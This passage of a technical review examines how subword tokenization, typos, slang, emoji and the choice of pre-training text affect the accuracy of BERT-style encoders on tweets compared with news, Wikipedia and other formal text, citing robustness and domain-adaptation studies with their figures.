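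*Fast WordPiece Tokenization* (Song et al., 2020) gives an example with a vocabulary of six units: a, abcdx, ##b, ##c, ##cdy and ##dz. Given the string "abcdz", the tokenizer finds no unit for abcdz, abcd, abc or ab, so it takes a, then ##b, ##c and ##dz. Given "abcz", it takes a, ##b and ##c, but the vocabulary has no ##z, so it discards these pieces and replaces the whole word with a marker for an unknown word.

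The same steps apply in a well-known example from Kumar, Makhija and Gupta (2020), in *Noisy Text Data*. BERT has a unit for "nature" but none for the misspelling "natuee", so the tokenizer takes the longest match at the start, "nat", then "##ue", and finally "##e". In the same sentence, "rathee", a misspelling of "rather", becomes "rat" and "##hee". The sentence has 12 words, and four typing errors lengthen it from 13 units to 17. One of the four, "abd" for "and", isn't split because BERT's vocabulary contains "abd".

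Tokenizers also split slang that was rare in the pre-training text. In *A Study of Slang Representation Methods*, Kolla, Ilievski and colleagues (2022) found that BERT splits "lol" into lo and ##l. Hong, Kim and colleagues (2021) show in *AVocaDo* that even "tweet" becomes t, ##wee and ##t.

### What a split word costs the encoder

Splitting a word can be harmless. BERT splits the correctly spelled "communicates" into communicate and ##s, and the two vectors together represent the word fairly well. But when it splits the misspelling "natuee" into nat, ##ue and ##e, the vectors don't represent the meaning of "nature", because BERT learned them from other words. Its later layers can still use the rest of the sentence to infer the intended word, but they start from misleading vectors.

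Labelling individual words adds another difficulty. For part-of-speech tagging and name finding, Nguyen and colleagues predict each word's label from the encoder's final vector for its first piece. For "natuee", that piece is "nat", although its vector also reflects the surrounding words.

Splitting words into fragments also makes the input longer. *Beyond Clean Accuracy* (2026) found that at a typo rate of 40%, BERT's input grew by 29.8% on a standard English test of sentiment and by 29.1% on one of inference between sentences.

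WordPiece can't split an emoji into letters, so it replaces any emoji missing from its vocabulary with the unknown-word marker. A laughing face and a crying face become identical if both are missing. RoBERTa's version of byte-pair encoding starts from bytes, the numbers from 0 to 255 that computers use to store text, so it can represent any emoji, but often only as several fragments.

BERTweet avoids much of this. Nguyen and colleagues learned its 64,000 subwords from tweets, so frequent slang can have its own subword. Before that step, they replaced each emoji with its name as text, every user name with one placeholder and every link with another, so the encoder uses no subwords for the random letters of a web address. The tweets still average 25 subwords for roughly 19 words, or about 1.3 per word. *Time to Take Emoji Seriously* (2019) describes a way to adapt an existing model with less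 computation, by adding tokens for 2,740 emoji to the vocabulary of multilingual BERT and continuing its training.

### The typo experiments of 2020

Sun, Hashimoto and colleagues (2020), in *Adv-BERT*, fine-tuned BERT to label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, then added typing errors to the test sentences. They identified the most and least informative words by measuring how strongly each word affected the model's error. The table gives accuracy.

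| Typos per sentence (at most) | In the most informative words | In the least informative words | In random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.9 | 92.9 | 92.9 |
| 1 | 69.0 | 91.7 | 86.1 |
| 5 | 53.6 | 87.2 | 60.8 |
| 10 | 53.0 | 83.9 | 39.3 |

One typo in an important word lowers the score by 24 points, while ten typos in unimportant words lower it by nine. The damaging typos tend to be in words that carry the sentiment. In one sentence, the program changed "inspire" to "inspird", which BERT splits into ins, ##pi and ##rd.

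These figures are close to a worst case. For each chosen word, the program tried several kinds of typo, such as a missing letter or a neighbouring key, and stopped as soon as one changed the model's answer. If none did, it kept the most harmful one and moved to the next word. Because the program chose typos for their effect even when it picked the words at random, accuracy with ten typos could fall to 39.3 on a task where guessing gets about 50. On questions about Wikipedia passages, a single typo in the question's most informative word cut F1 from 88.2 to 45.9.

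The study also contains a ranking reversal, though a doubtful one. Two older neural networks, which Sun and colleagues trained on the same task, scored about 7 points below BERT on clean text but more than 20 points above it with five typos per sentence. However, the program had picked the typos to make BERT fail, and the older networks received the same sentences. One of the two also used character information, which Sun and colleagues credit with making it more robust. It outscored the other by 0.3 points on clean text and 0.6 after five typos, so character information explains very little of the lead over BERT.

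Kumar and colleagues tested something closer to the average case. They replaced a fixed share of characters, chosen at random, with neighbours on the keyboard in both the training and test data. With 10% of characters replaced, BERT's F1 fell from 89 to 70 on film-review sentences and from 93 to 62 on full reviews, even though the model was fine-tuned on equally noisy text. That is heavy noise, since about 41% of five-letter words contain an error at this rate.

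They also tested BERT on sentence similarity without WordPiece, passing it whole words and replacing any word missing from its vocabulary with the unknown-word marker. Its score on clean text fell from 0.89 to 0.69. With 10% noise, it scored 0.41, versus 0.65 with WordPiece. Even bad fragments evidently help the encoder more than the unknown-word marker does.

### Why slang is not a kind of typo

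Random typos are a poor model of social media writing. Spellings such as "ur" and "lol" recur in millions of posts with a stable meaning, so an encoder can learn them, whereas a typing error is usually unique. *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025), a survey, cites evidence that even simple word vectors capture deliberate spellings such as "goooood" to some extent. It also reports that artificial errors generally do more damage than natural ones.

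Training a model to handle typos does not prepare it for slang either. *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019) found that adding random errors to the training text had minimal effect on translating Reddit posts. Few of the oddities in those posts were spelling errors. They included new words, emoticons and shortenings such as the French "catho" for "catholique", which one or two typing errors would not produce.

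In *When Informal Text Breaks NLI*, Aluguvelly (2026) tested the features of informal writing separately. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Aluguvelly trained two encoders on clean text and tested them on altered versions of the same test sentences. The encoders were ELECTRA-small, which has 14 million parameters and uses WordPiece, and RoBERTa Large. The table shows accuracy on the test set where it fell most, whose sentences come from image captions.

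| Change to the test sentences | ELECTRA-small | RoBERTa Large |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.1 | 93.1 |
| Slang, such as "gonna" and "homie" | 88.0 | 92.8 |
| Emoji in place of common nouns and verbs | 80.9 | 85.1 |
| A filler such as "no cap" or "tbh" at the end | 80.2 | 89.8 |

Slang barely lowered the scores of ELECTRA and RoBERTa, because both tokenizers could represent it. Emoji lowered both scores by about 8 points, but affected the two tokenizers differently. ELECTRA's tokenizer produced the unknown-word marker in 93.6% of the altered examples. RoBERTa's never did, but its units per word rose from 1.15 to 1.35.

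The filler words are the most informative about cause, because ELECTRA lost 9 points on them even though they produced no unknown words and raised RoBERTa's units per word by only 1.8%. The training examples contained no phrases like "deadass", and ELECTRA often treated them as a sign that the sentences contradicted each other. Adding altered sentences to the training data restored its accuracy on fillers to 89.4. Turning emoji back into words restored accuracy on the emoji test to 88.7, but this repair was easier because it reversed the same replacement table that had created the emoji. Real posts probably use emoji alongside nouns more often than in place of them, so the 8-point loss is likely to overstate the effect on ordinary tweets.

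RoBERTa stayed ahead of ELECTRA throughout. ELECTRA was 1.2 points ahead of GPT-4o-mini, a small chatbot model from OpenAI, on clean text but 2.1 points behind it on emoji. How models handle input can therefore reverse a ranking by itself.

### Correcting tweets and adding slang words

If unfamiliar spelling were the main reason general encoders trail on tweets, correcting the spelling should help them catch up. Nguyen and colleagues tested this by running each encoder on two versions of their tweet datasets. Both versions used the placeholders and wrote emoji as words, and the second also replaced non-standard words with standard ones using normalization dictionaries. The table shows how many points each encoder gained or lost from that correction.

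| Test on tweets | BERTweet | RoBERTa Base | RoBERTa Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging, Ritter11 | −0.6 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| Tagging, ARK | −0.7 | −0.2 | −0.5 |
| Tagging, Tweebank | −0.5 | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| Entities, WNUT 2016 | −0.8 | −0.5 | −0.6 |
| Entities, WNUT 2017 | −0.9 | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| Sentiment | −0.4 | +0.2 | −0.3 |
| Irony | −0.3 | +0.2 | −1.3 |

Correcting tweets with dictionaries made BERTweet worse on every test, which is unsurprising because it was pre-trained on uncorrected tweets. RoBERTa Base was pre-trained on edited text and should have benefited, but mostly did not. BERTweet's average lead over it shrank only from 2.4 points to 2.0, mainly because BERTweet got worse. Dictionaries correct only the words they list, so better ones might do more. Correction also deletes information, such as the emphasis in "goooood", and Nguyen and colleagues conclude that it is a lossy kind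 of translation.

Kolla and colleagues changed the vocabulary instead of the text. They added the words of an online slang dictionary to BERTweet's vocabulary so that the tokenizer kept them whole, but F1 fell from 67.4 to 60.6 on sentiment, from 80.2 to 76.2 on hate speech and from 67.5 to 63.5 on offensive language. A likely reason is that the new words started without useful vectors and were trained only on a small fine-tuning set, whereas the pieces of a slang word already had vectors trained on hundreds of millions of tweets.

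Hong and colleagues got the opposite result with BERT, and their method may explain why. They took new words from the task's labelled data, so the model had examples to learn from, and stopped adding them once the average number of units per word fell below a threshold. During fine-tuning, they also gave the model each text split both the old way and the new way, and trained it to produce similar vectors for both. F1 rose from 55.5 to 68.5 on product reviews and from 84.5 to 89.3 on news. Without the added training step, the gain on reviews was less than half as large, and the expanded vocabulary did worse than the original on biomedical text. They tested no tweets, but their results show that a better vocabulary can help if the model also learns what the new units mean.

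*Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) compares two versions of a small language model that use the same tokenizer and therefore split every typo into the same fragments. One version builds the vector for each unit from the unit's bytes, so similar spellings get similar vectors. That version's predictions changed less when the input contained typos. Fragmentation hurts partly because ordinary subword vectors ignore spelling, and it can't explain errors on words that the tokenizer handles well but that were not in the encoder's training text.

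### Bytes, characters and pixels

A model can also read characters or bytes instead of subwords, so that a typo changes one or two units and leaves the rest of the word intact. *KOMBO* (2026) reports that Korean models with subword units were highly vulnerable to typos, while the performance of those with characters or parts of characters declined gradually. *TokSuite* (2025) likewise found that tokenizers that keep whole words intact are more affected by single-character errors than those with smaller pieces. In *Beyond Clean Accuracy*, a model that reads an image of the text lost 3.5% of its sentiment accuracy at a 40% typo rate, against 20.4% for BERT. These losses are relative to each model's own accuracy on clean text, so they do not show which model is better on noisy text.

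Splitting text into characters makes the input longer. A ten-letter word that could be one subword becomes ten units, and the computation needed to compare every unit with every other grows with the square of the length. Each character also carries less meaning than a word. In *A Vocabulary-Free Multilingual Neural Tokenizer for End-to-End Task Learning*, Islam, Aguilar and colleagues (2022) trained small models from scratch on English sentence inference. Their character-based baseline reached 51.0% accuracy, while models using three subword tokenizers reached about 57%. A model using a trainable tokenizer, which groups characters into pieces and adjusts the grouping to the task, reached 58.2%.

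Byte-level models compare less well with subword models on real social media text than they do in the typo tests. *SMILE* (Bashlovkina, Matthews and colleagues, 2023) compared models on 11 tasks, seven of them on tweets. ByT5, which reads text as bytes, averaged 59.4 on the tweet tasks. mT5, a subword model pre-trained on the same multilingual web text, averaged 60.9.

They also tested a compromise called byte fallback on T5, a Google model with 32,000 subwords learned from web text. They replaced its 256 rarest subwords with the 256 possible bytes, so the tokenizer could spell out any emoji or odd word instead of producing the unknown-word marker. After pre-training on the same web text, this version gained 1.20 points on the tweet average and 0.87 across all 11 tasks. The second gain is about six times the standard deviation between repeated fine-tuning runs (0.14), so it is unlikely to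 be due to chance.

Byte fallback stopped helping once both the tokenizer and the model had learned from social media text. That change alone raised the tweet average by 5.40 points, and adding byte fallback reduced the gain to 4.83. A vocabulary learned from posts already covers most of the text that byte fallback is meant to handle. Byte fallback is therefore most useful for a general encoder that its developers cannot retrain, though it provides only about a fifth of the gain that retraining would.

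### Tokenizer rankings on news and Wikipedia

Tokenizers can also be ranked by how many tokens they need per word. In *The Tokenizer Tax Across 24 European Languages*, Ovcharov (2026) measured this on Ukrainian text for the tokenizers of large generative models. Fewer tokens per word mean shorter input and lower cost.

| Tokenizer | News | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.158 | 2.522 |
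| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.317 | 2.674 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 2.349 | 2.737 |
| GPT-4o | 2.451 | 2.825 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 3.068 | 3.403 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3.617 | 3.974 |

All six kept their order, although each needed more units per word on Wikipedia. Ovcharov concludes that a single measurement on any representative Ukrainian text predicts the ranking everywhere, including legal text. But among the six models the paper scores on both legal text and news, Amazon's Nova Pro ranks third on one and fifth on the other. The study included no social media text, so it doesn't show whether the order would hold on Ukrainian tweets. It also measured efficiency, in units per word, rather than accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the most efficient tokenizer on tweets would belong to the most accurate model.

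## How the pre-training text favours one domain over another

Correcting the spelling of tweets reduced BERTweet's lead over RoBERTa Base by only about 0.4 points, so most of that lead has some other source. The obvious candidate is each encoder's pre-training text. Researchers test this by changing only that text and keeping the rest of the model the same. These experiments have mostly found that an encoder improves on text like its pre-training text and gets slightly worse on other text, which is enough to reverse the ranking of two models with close scores.

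### Two measures of distance

Vocabulary overlap compares lists of frequent words. For each of two collections, a researcher lists the k most frequent words, leaving out words such as "the" and "of", and counts the words that are on both lists:

overlap = 100 × (number of words on both lists) / k

Suppose each list has five words (k = 5). The list for news is "government", "police", "match", "win" and "year", and the list for tweets is "lol", "ur", "match", "win" and "year". Three words are on both lists, so the overlap is 60%. Real lists are much longer. *Don't Stop Pretraining* (Gururangan et al., 2020) used 10,000 words per domain.

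Vocabulary overlap figures are comparable only if they are based on equally long lists of the most frequent words. *Multi-Source (Pre-)Training for Cross-Domain Measurement, Unit and Context Extraction* (2023) gives the overlap between two scientific collections as 89% for the 500 most frequent words and 45% for the 1,000 most frequent. Those percentages equal about 445 and 450 shared words, so doubling the list length would have added only about five. The figures for the paper's other two pairs of collections also halve almost exactly, which looks like a calculation error.

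The other measure, masked-word loss, repeats the pre-training exercise on a sample of the new domain without changing the model, and averages the penalties:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Here p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first hidden word, and so on. Two hidden words with penalties of 0.69 and 4.61 give an average loss of 2.65. A high loss means the model predicts the text poorly.

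Vocabulary overlap between the pre-training text and the test text can be calculated without running a model, but it ignores word order. An encoder's prediction loss on the test text takes context into account, but encoders with different vocabularies predict different tokens, so their losses are not comparable. Short texts also tend to have a higher loss because they give the encoder less context.

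### Adapting RoBERTa to four domains

Gururangan and colleagues asked whether an encoder as broadly trained as RoBERTa still gains from specializing. They used domain-adaptive pre-training, which continues a model's pre-training on unlabelled text from the target domain. They trained four copies of RoBERTa Base this way, one each on biomedical papers, computer science papers, news articles and Amazon reviews. The four domains do not include tweets. Each copy made one pass through 2 to 8 billion tokens. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on two classification tasks per domain, with five random seeds.

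Gururangan and colleagues first measured how much each domain overlapped with samples of text like RoBERTa's pre-training text. *Recognising Biomedical Names* (2021) quotes their overlap figures as 27.3% for biomedical papers and 19.2% for computer science. News and reviews overlapped much more, and they expected adaptation to help least in those two domains.

A copy adapted to an unrelated domain was also fine-tuned for each task, to check that any gain came from the kind of text and not just from more training. This was the computer science model for news tasks, the biomedical model for reviews, the news model for computer science tasks, and the reviews model for biomedical tasks. Scores are F1.

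| Domain | Task | RoBERTa | Adapted to this domain | Adapted to the wrong domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical | Chemical–protein relations | 81.9 | 84.2 | 79.4 |
| Biomedical | Role of each sentence in an abstract | 87.2 | 87.6 | 86.9 |
| Computer science | Purpose of a citation | 63.0 | 75.4 | 66.4 |
| Computer science | Relations between concepts | 77.3 | 80.8 | 79.2 |
| News | Partisan or not | 86.6 | 88.2 | 76.4 |
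| News | Topic | 93.9 | 93.9 | 93.5 |
| Reviews | Helpful or not | 65.1 | 66.5 | 65.1 |
| Reviews | Sentiment of film reviews | 95.0 | 95.4 | 94.1 |

On all eight tasks, the model adapted to the task's own domain beat the one adapted to a different domain. The model adapted to a different domain scored below plain RoBERTa on five tasks, matched it on one and beat it on the two computer science tasks.

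The gains from adaptation were largest in computer science, the domain with the lowest overlap. However, the 12-point gain on citations comes from a test set of only 139 items, and RoBERTa's score there had a standard deviation of 5.8 points across seeds. The gain on partisan news is unreliable. That test set has 65 articles, the researchers discarded and repeated failed runs on the task, and adaptation lowered the score on the development split from 84.0 to 79.1.

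Masked-word loss measures how much worse each copy became in exchange for its gains. In the table below, each row is a model and each column is a kind of text that the model was not trained on. Lower loss is better.

| Model | Text like RoBERTa's | Biomedical | Computer science | News | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 1.19 | 1.32 | 1.63 | 1.08 | 2.10 |
| Adapted to biomedical papers | 1.63 | 0.99 | 1.63 | 1.69 | 2.59 |
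| Adapted to computer science | 1.82 | 1.43 | 1.34 | 1.92 | 2.78 |
| Adapted to news | 1.33 | 1.50 | 1.82 | 1.16 | 2.16 |
| Adapted to reviews | 2.07 | 2.23 | 2.44 | 2.27 | 1.93 |

Adapting RoBERTa to reviews improved its loss on reviews by 0.17 and worsened it on news by 1.19. The change on news is equivalent to the typical probability of the correct word falling from 34% to 10%. Fine-tuning repairs some of this damage, so the drop does not carry over in full to fine-tuned scores, but a change of this kind could reverse a ranking. Adapting RoBERTa to news did not improve its loss even on news, because its original pre-training text already contained plenty of news.

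Reviews are close to RoBERTa's pre-training text when measured by overlap, but the furthest away when measured by loss. The small gains on the review tasks fit the overlap measure better. Gururangan and colleagues note that reviews are much shorter than the other documents, and they call the loss of adapted models a noisy predictor of similarity in some cases. Tweets are even shorter, so a high loss on tweets would not by itself prove that their language differs greatly from an encoder's pre-training text.

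### Adapting BERT to tweets and reviews

In *Cost-effective Selection of Pretraining Data*, Dai, Karimi and colleagues (2020) ran the same kind of experiment on social media. They made one model by continuing BERT's pre-training on 60 million tweets, about a fourteenth of BERTweet's collection, and another by continuing it on five million Yelp reviews of local businesses, which they call forum text. Both models kept BERT's vocabulary, so any difference from BERT comes from the added text, not the tokenizer.

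Dai and colleagues compared them with the original and with three scientific or medical models that other researchers had adapted from BERT. The table leaves out the one trained on hospital notes. Scores are F1, averaged over five runs.

| Task | Text | BERT | BioBERT | SciBERT | Twitter | Forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment about airlines | Tweets | 80.5 | 79.0 | 78.8 | 80.8 | 81.6 |
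| Names | Tweets | 78.0 | 75.2 | 77.4 | 79.0 | 77.0 |
| Reports of drug side effects | Tweets | 76.5 | 75.4 | 75.4 | 77.0 | 77.2 |
| Plans to get a flu vaccine | Tweets | 89.4 | 87.7 | 88.7 | 90.3 | 91.1 |
| Mentions of drug side effects | Reviews of medicines | 71.9 | 72.1 | 73.2 | 72.1 | 72.9 |
| Product features | Laptop reviews | 81.1 | 79.3 | 81.6 | 81.3 | 81.4 |
| Service features | Restaurant reviews | 87.5 | 84.9 | 86.7 | 87.4 | 89.3 |
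| Sentiment | Film reviews | 92.4 | 91.1 | 91.4 | 92.3 | 93.4 |
| Treatments and outcomes | Clinical trial papers | 41.5 | 42.1 | 42.4 | 40.5 | 41.5 |
| Tests, treatments and problems | Hospital notes | 85.8 | 87.4 | 87.3 | 84.8 | 85.2 |
| Names of DNA, RNA and so on | Biology papers | 72.5 | 74.2 | 73.6 | 72.2 | 72.5 |
| Research field | Titles of papers | 74.5 | 74.3 | 75.1 | 74.1 | 73.3 |

One of the two social media models came first on six of the eight social media tasks, and SciBERT came first on the other two. BioBERT, which was pre-trained on 18 billion tokens of biology papers, by far the largest collection in the study, scored below plain BERT on seven of the eight.

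Comparing BERT with the Twitter model gives a cleaner reversal than any in the Arabic or English benchmarks above, because the two share an architecture, a vocabulary and a starting point. The Twitter model beats BERT on all four tweet tasks and loses to it on all four tasks with scientific or medical text. The margins are only 0.3 to 1.0 points, and several are within the spread between runs, but all are in the expected direction. The formal text here is papers and hospital notes, so the result is not direct evidence about news or Wikipedia.

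On three of the four tweet tasks, the forum model, which was adapted to reviews, beat the Twitter model, though by only 0.2 points on drug side effects. Dai and colleagues offer two explanations: earlier research had found forum text to be a kind of average of all social media text, and tweets may be too short to learn much from. A simpler possibility is that a tweet about an airline is, in effect, a review of a business. On recognising names, where reviews offer less help, the Twitter model came first and the forum model scored a point below BERT.

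Gururangan and colleagues also tested whether an easily computed measure of text similarity could predict these results. For each pair of pre-training text and task, they compared the similarity of the two texts with the gain over BERT. The best measure, based on how often words and short phrases occur in each text, had a correlation of 0.519 with the gain, which accounts for about 27% of the variation. A version of vocabulary overlap reached 0.436. Such measures can help to shortlist a collection but can't determine which encoder will score highest. They also cite an earlier study in which a measure of this kind failed to predict BERT's scores on different domains of one inference test.

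### One architecture, several platforms

Bashlovkina and colleagues at Google trained models from scratch, so they could keep the amount of training the same across models as well as the design. They first compared posts from Twitter and Reddit with web text from the same months of 2020. For each month they learned a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens from each source and computed the Jaccard distance between the two vocabularies. This is 1 minus the number of shared tokens divided by the number of distinct tokens across both lists. The two five-word lists above share 3 of 7 distinct words, so their distance is 0.57. The distance between the real vocabularies was always above 0.65, so they shared fewer than about 26,000 of their 50,000 tokens.

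Seven of the eleven tasks in the SMILE benchmark use tweets, and the other four use Reddit posts, Yelp reviews and comments on news sites. The models are 220-million-parameter versions of T5, which combines an encoder with a decoder that generates the answer as text. One version was pre-trained on C4, a filtered collection of web pages with almost no social media. The others were pre-trained on posts published in 2022, either from four platforms together (nearly all from Twitter, Reddit and Facebook) or from a single platform. All were trained for the same number of steps.

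The social media models also had their own tokenizers, so the researchers tested the effects of the text and the tokenizer separately. Social media text with the old tokenizer raised the average over the eleven tasks by 2.77 points, a new tokenizer with the old text raised it by 1.83, and both together raised it by 3.73. The text contributed more than the tokenizer, and the two gains partly overlap.

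The next table compares the platforms. Its first column averages the scores by platform, so that the seven Twitter tasks do not dominate the average. GLUE and its harder successor SuperGLUE test general English.

| Pre-training text | All platforms | Tweet tasks | GLUE | SuperGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages (C4) | 68.22 | 62.26 | 83.82 | 62.58 |
| Four platforms | 70.23 | 67.66 | 82.79 | 59.88 |
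| Twitter | 70.11 | 68.12 | 82.08 | 57.63 |
| Reddit | 69.94 | 66.80 | 84.13 | 62.42 |
| Facebook | 69.74 | 66.23 | 80.12 | 59.88 |

The four social media figures in the first column are averages of the paper's scores for each platform. The averages printed in the paper, between 67.11 and 67.60, do not match those scores and would wrongly put all four models below the one trained on web pages. The order of the four models and the gaps between them are nearly the same with either set of averages. In the first column, all four are within half a point of each other. On the tweet tasks, the model trained on Twitter text is best by a modest margin. The Facebook model, trained without any tweets, gained about 4 points on those tasks, two thirds of what the Twitter model gained. The gain on tweets therefore comes mostly from features that posts on different platforms share.

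The model trained on web pages and the four-platform model swap ranks between tweets and GLUE: the web model is about 5 points behind on tweets and 1 point ahead on GLUE. But the Reddit model leads the web model on tweets and also, very slightly, on GLUE, so training on social media text does not always weaken a model's general English. Facebook text did the most harm, especially on a GLUE test of judging whether a sentence is grammatical, where the Facebook model scored 32.2, the web model 50.5 and the Reddit model 52.1. Platforms whose models score about the same on social media tasks are 4 points apart on GLUE. The GLUE results have no repeated runs, so the small gaps among them could be chance.

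Training on both kinds of text worked better still. A model trained first on web pages (20% of its training) and then on posts (80%) averaged 66.63 over the eleven tasks, compared with 66.12 for posts alone and 62.39 for web pages alone. This is encouraging for domain-adaptive pre-training, which follows the same order. A model that switched from web pages to posts halfway through training, keeping its original tokenizer, gained 2.27 points, about 80% of the gain from training on posts from the start.

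### Closeness against quantity

These results support matching the pre-training text to the task, but text that matches well is usually scarce. In early T5 experiments, published by 2020, pre-training on Wikipedia and books instead of general web pages raised the exact-match score on MultiRC, a reading test that draws heavily on fiction, from 25.8 to 50.9 with the same amount of training.

When two encoders are pre-trained on the same amount of text, the one whose text is closer to the test domain can rank higher. *Pre-training Data Quality and Quantity for a Low-Resource Language* (Micallef, Gatt and colleagues, 2022) compared an encoder trained on the 79,134 sentences of the Maltese Wikipedia with one trained on the same number of Maltese sentences from 19 kinds of text, including news, law and blogs. The Wikipedia encoder was better at finding names in Wikipedia sentences, while the mixed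 encoder was better at judging sentiment in comments on news articles and social media.

The amount of pre-training text mattered more than whether it matched the test domain. An encoder trained on the whole collection, which has about 250 times as many tokens as Wikipedia alone, had an F1 of 86.8 on the Wikipedia names, against 68.0 for the Wikipedia encoder. On sentiment, the scores were 79.0 and 54.0. The larger collection helped much less on the Wikipedia names when the researchers started from multilingual BERT. Further training on Wikipedia alone gave 85.0 and further training on the whole collection gave 86.6, a difference that could be due to chance. A model already trained on varied text seems to need less text from the test domain.

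Results on clinical abstracts in Gururangan and colleagues' study support the same conclusion. In one version of the task, RoBERTa scored 79.3 after training on only 500 labelled abstracts. Adapting it first to 47 GB of biomedical papers raised the score to 82.5. Adapting it instead to 27 MB of unlabelled abstracts from the same collection as the test raised it to 83.4, with less than a thousandth of the text. Few tasks come with 180,000 unlabelled documents from the same source as the test data, but social media tasks often do.

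Tweet encoders do show the effects of a shortage of text. *IndoBERTweet* (2021), a paper mainly about Indonesian, includes an English test in which the researchers gave RoBERTa a vocabulary learned from tweets and continued its pre-training on 42 million tweets. The resulting model scored 2.2 points below BERTweet, which was pre-trained on about 20 times as many. The researchers attribute the gap partly to the smaller collection and partly to the different tokenizer, but the experiment does not separate the two effects.

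Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Quattoni (2025), in *Domain Pre-training Impact on Representations*, used BERT to study the effects of the closeness and quantity of pre-training text directly. They trained models on each of seven small collections of 56,000 to 100 million words, one of them 21 million words of tweets, both from scratch and by continuing BERT's pre-training. Instead of fine-tuning, they trained a simple classifier on each model's vectors with 100 to 1,000 labelled examples, to measure what the vectors had gained from pre-training alone. In most cases, a model trained from scratch on a small collection matched BERT, which was trained on 3.3 billion words, on the task that the collection came from. Continuing BERT's pre-training on a collection sometimes improved results on other tasks and sometimes worsened them.

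They explained the difference by coverage, the share of the words and short phrases in the task's text that also occur in the pre-training collection:

coverage = (phrases found in both) / (phrases found in the task's text)

Across all tasks, the rank correlation between coverage and the gain from adaptation was 0.74, higher than any Dai and colleagues found. But coverage also rises with the size of the collection, since 100 million words contain more phrases than 56,000 do. Part of the correlation may therefore be due to size. Dai and colleagues avoided this by measuring similarity on samples of 10 million tokens each, which may partly explain why their correlations are lower.

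None of these experiments isolates what makes one text close to another. Posts differ from web pages in spelling, topic, length and tone, and changing the pre-training collection changes them all together. The Yelp model's gain on airline tweets could come from pre-training on opinions about businesses, on informal phrasing, or on both.

### Whether very large collections have removed the effect

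Modern encoders learn from so much of the web that they may have seen enough of every domain for these effects to disappear. Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Legal Domain Adaptation of Modern BERT Models*, tested this on ModernBERT, which was pre-trained on 2 trillion tokens, about 500 times as many as BERT. They continued its pre-training on 8.3 million US court opinions, or 13 billion words, which added less than 1% to the text it had already processed.

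| Task on US law | ModernBERT | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| Subject area of a Supreme Court opinion (F1) | 65.3 | 67.5 |
| Choosing the right legal holding (F1) | 74.8 | 76.1 |
| Finding the passage that an opinion cites (% in top ten) | 70.6 | 71.5 |
| Finding the rule for a bar exam question (% in top ten) | 2.6 | 5.3 |

The gains of 1 to 3 points are statistically significant and about as large as those reported for the first adapted BERT models. The bar exam result matters least because both models almost always fail. The larger version of ModernBERT gained only 0.7 points on Supreme Court opinions, which could be chance, but it gained a significant 1.7 points on holdings.

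Older legal encoders were trained on far less text than ModernBERT but also scored slightly higher than its unadapted version, with 65.9 on Supreme Court opinions and 75.4 on holdings. Judging by these scores, 500 times as much general text helped about as much as a modest amount of legal text, though ModernBERT's ability to process long documents also affects the Supreme Court score.

Training a legal model from scratch with its own legal vocabulary had often been the best strategy for older encoders, but here it mostly did worse than continuing to train ModernBERT, except on the two search tasks with the smaller model. Stammbach and Henderson suggest that 2 trillion tokens of general text are too valuable to throw away, and that ModernBERT's vocabulary already suits legal text, which it splits into only 1.9% more tokens than the specialized tokenizer does.

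The study does not cover social media, and its results may not hold for tweets. Web crawls already contain some informal writing, so further training on tweets might help less, but the general vocabulary probably fits slang less well than it fits court opinions. Specializing in US opinions also made ModernBERT worse at filling in missing terms from the European Court of Human Rights, a different body of law in the same language.

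## Task type, text length, model size and date as rival explanations

Experiments on pre-training text keep the task fixed and change the encoder. Most published comparisons of news and tweets are less controlled. The news and tweet tests often differ in task, text length and year of writing, and the encoders differ in size and design. Any of these differences can reverse the ranking of two models even if the domain has no effect.

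### Tasks tied to one kind of text

*TweetEval* (2020), an early benchmark for English tweets, has seven classification tasks: sentiment, emotion, irony, hate speech, offensive language, stance and emoji prediction. Two of the best-known tests on formal text instead require models to locate words within a text. CoNLL-2003, described in *CrossNER* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2020) as the most popular dataset for named entity recognition, consists of Reuters news stories, and SQuAD uses Wikipedia passages. Even within tweets, encoder rankings can change with the type of task, as they did for BERTweet and the larger general encoders.

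How much the pre-training text matters also depends on the task. In *The Interplay of Variant, Size, and Task Type*, Inoue, Alhafni and colleagues (2021) trained one encoder on Modern Standard Arabic, one on dialects and one on classical Arabic, all with the same design, vocabulary and number of training steps. For each of 12 datasets, they measured the gap between the best and worst of the three.

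| Task | Datasets | Average gap, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Named entity recognition | 1 | 14.5 |
| Sentiment | 3 | 8.2 |
| Identifying the dialect | 4 | 3.8 |
| Identifying the metre of a poem | 1 | 1.3 |
| Part-of-speech tagging | 3 | 0.7 |

The gap between encoders is about 20 times larger for named entity recognition than for tagging, partly because every encoder tags more than 92% of words correctly, which leaves little room for them to differ. A study that tested named entity recognition in news and tagging in tweets would therefore find large differences between encoders in news and almost none in tweets. The three collections also differed in size, from 107 GB of standard Arabic to 6 GB of classical, but size explains little. When Inoue and colleagues cut the standard collection to 6 GB, the average score fell by only 0.6 points and stayed 3.9 points above the classical encoder's.

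The sentiment results from Inoue and colleagues also show that platform and language variety can be confounded. All three sentiment datasets consist of tweets, yet the standard Arabic encoder beat the dialect encoder on each, by 1.2 to 3.7 points. They estimate that 57% to 78% of the sentences in those datasets are in standard Arabic. An encoder's lead on Arabic tweets could therefore come from better handling of dialect, of Twitter writing style, or of both.

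Datasets for the same task can use different labels. In Liu and colleagues' collection, the Reuters stories have four entity types, and each of five further domains has its own list. Annotators of the politics texts label a politician as "politician" and keep "person" for everyone else. A model that has learned only the Reuters labels would mark a senator as a person, which would count as an error even though the model had found the name. All five further domains come from Wikipedia, so "domain" here means topic. Labels also differ between news and tweets. The WNUT 2016 dataset of tweets has ten entity types, so part of the difference between a score near 90 on news and one near 50 on those tweets may come from a harder set of labels.

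### One task and several sources of text

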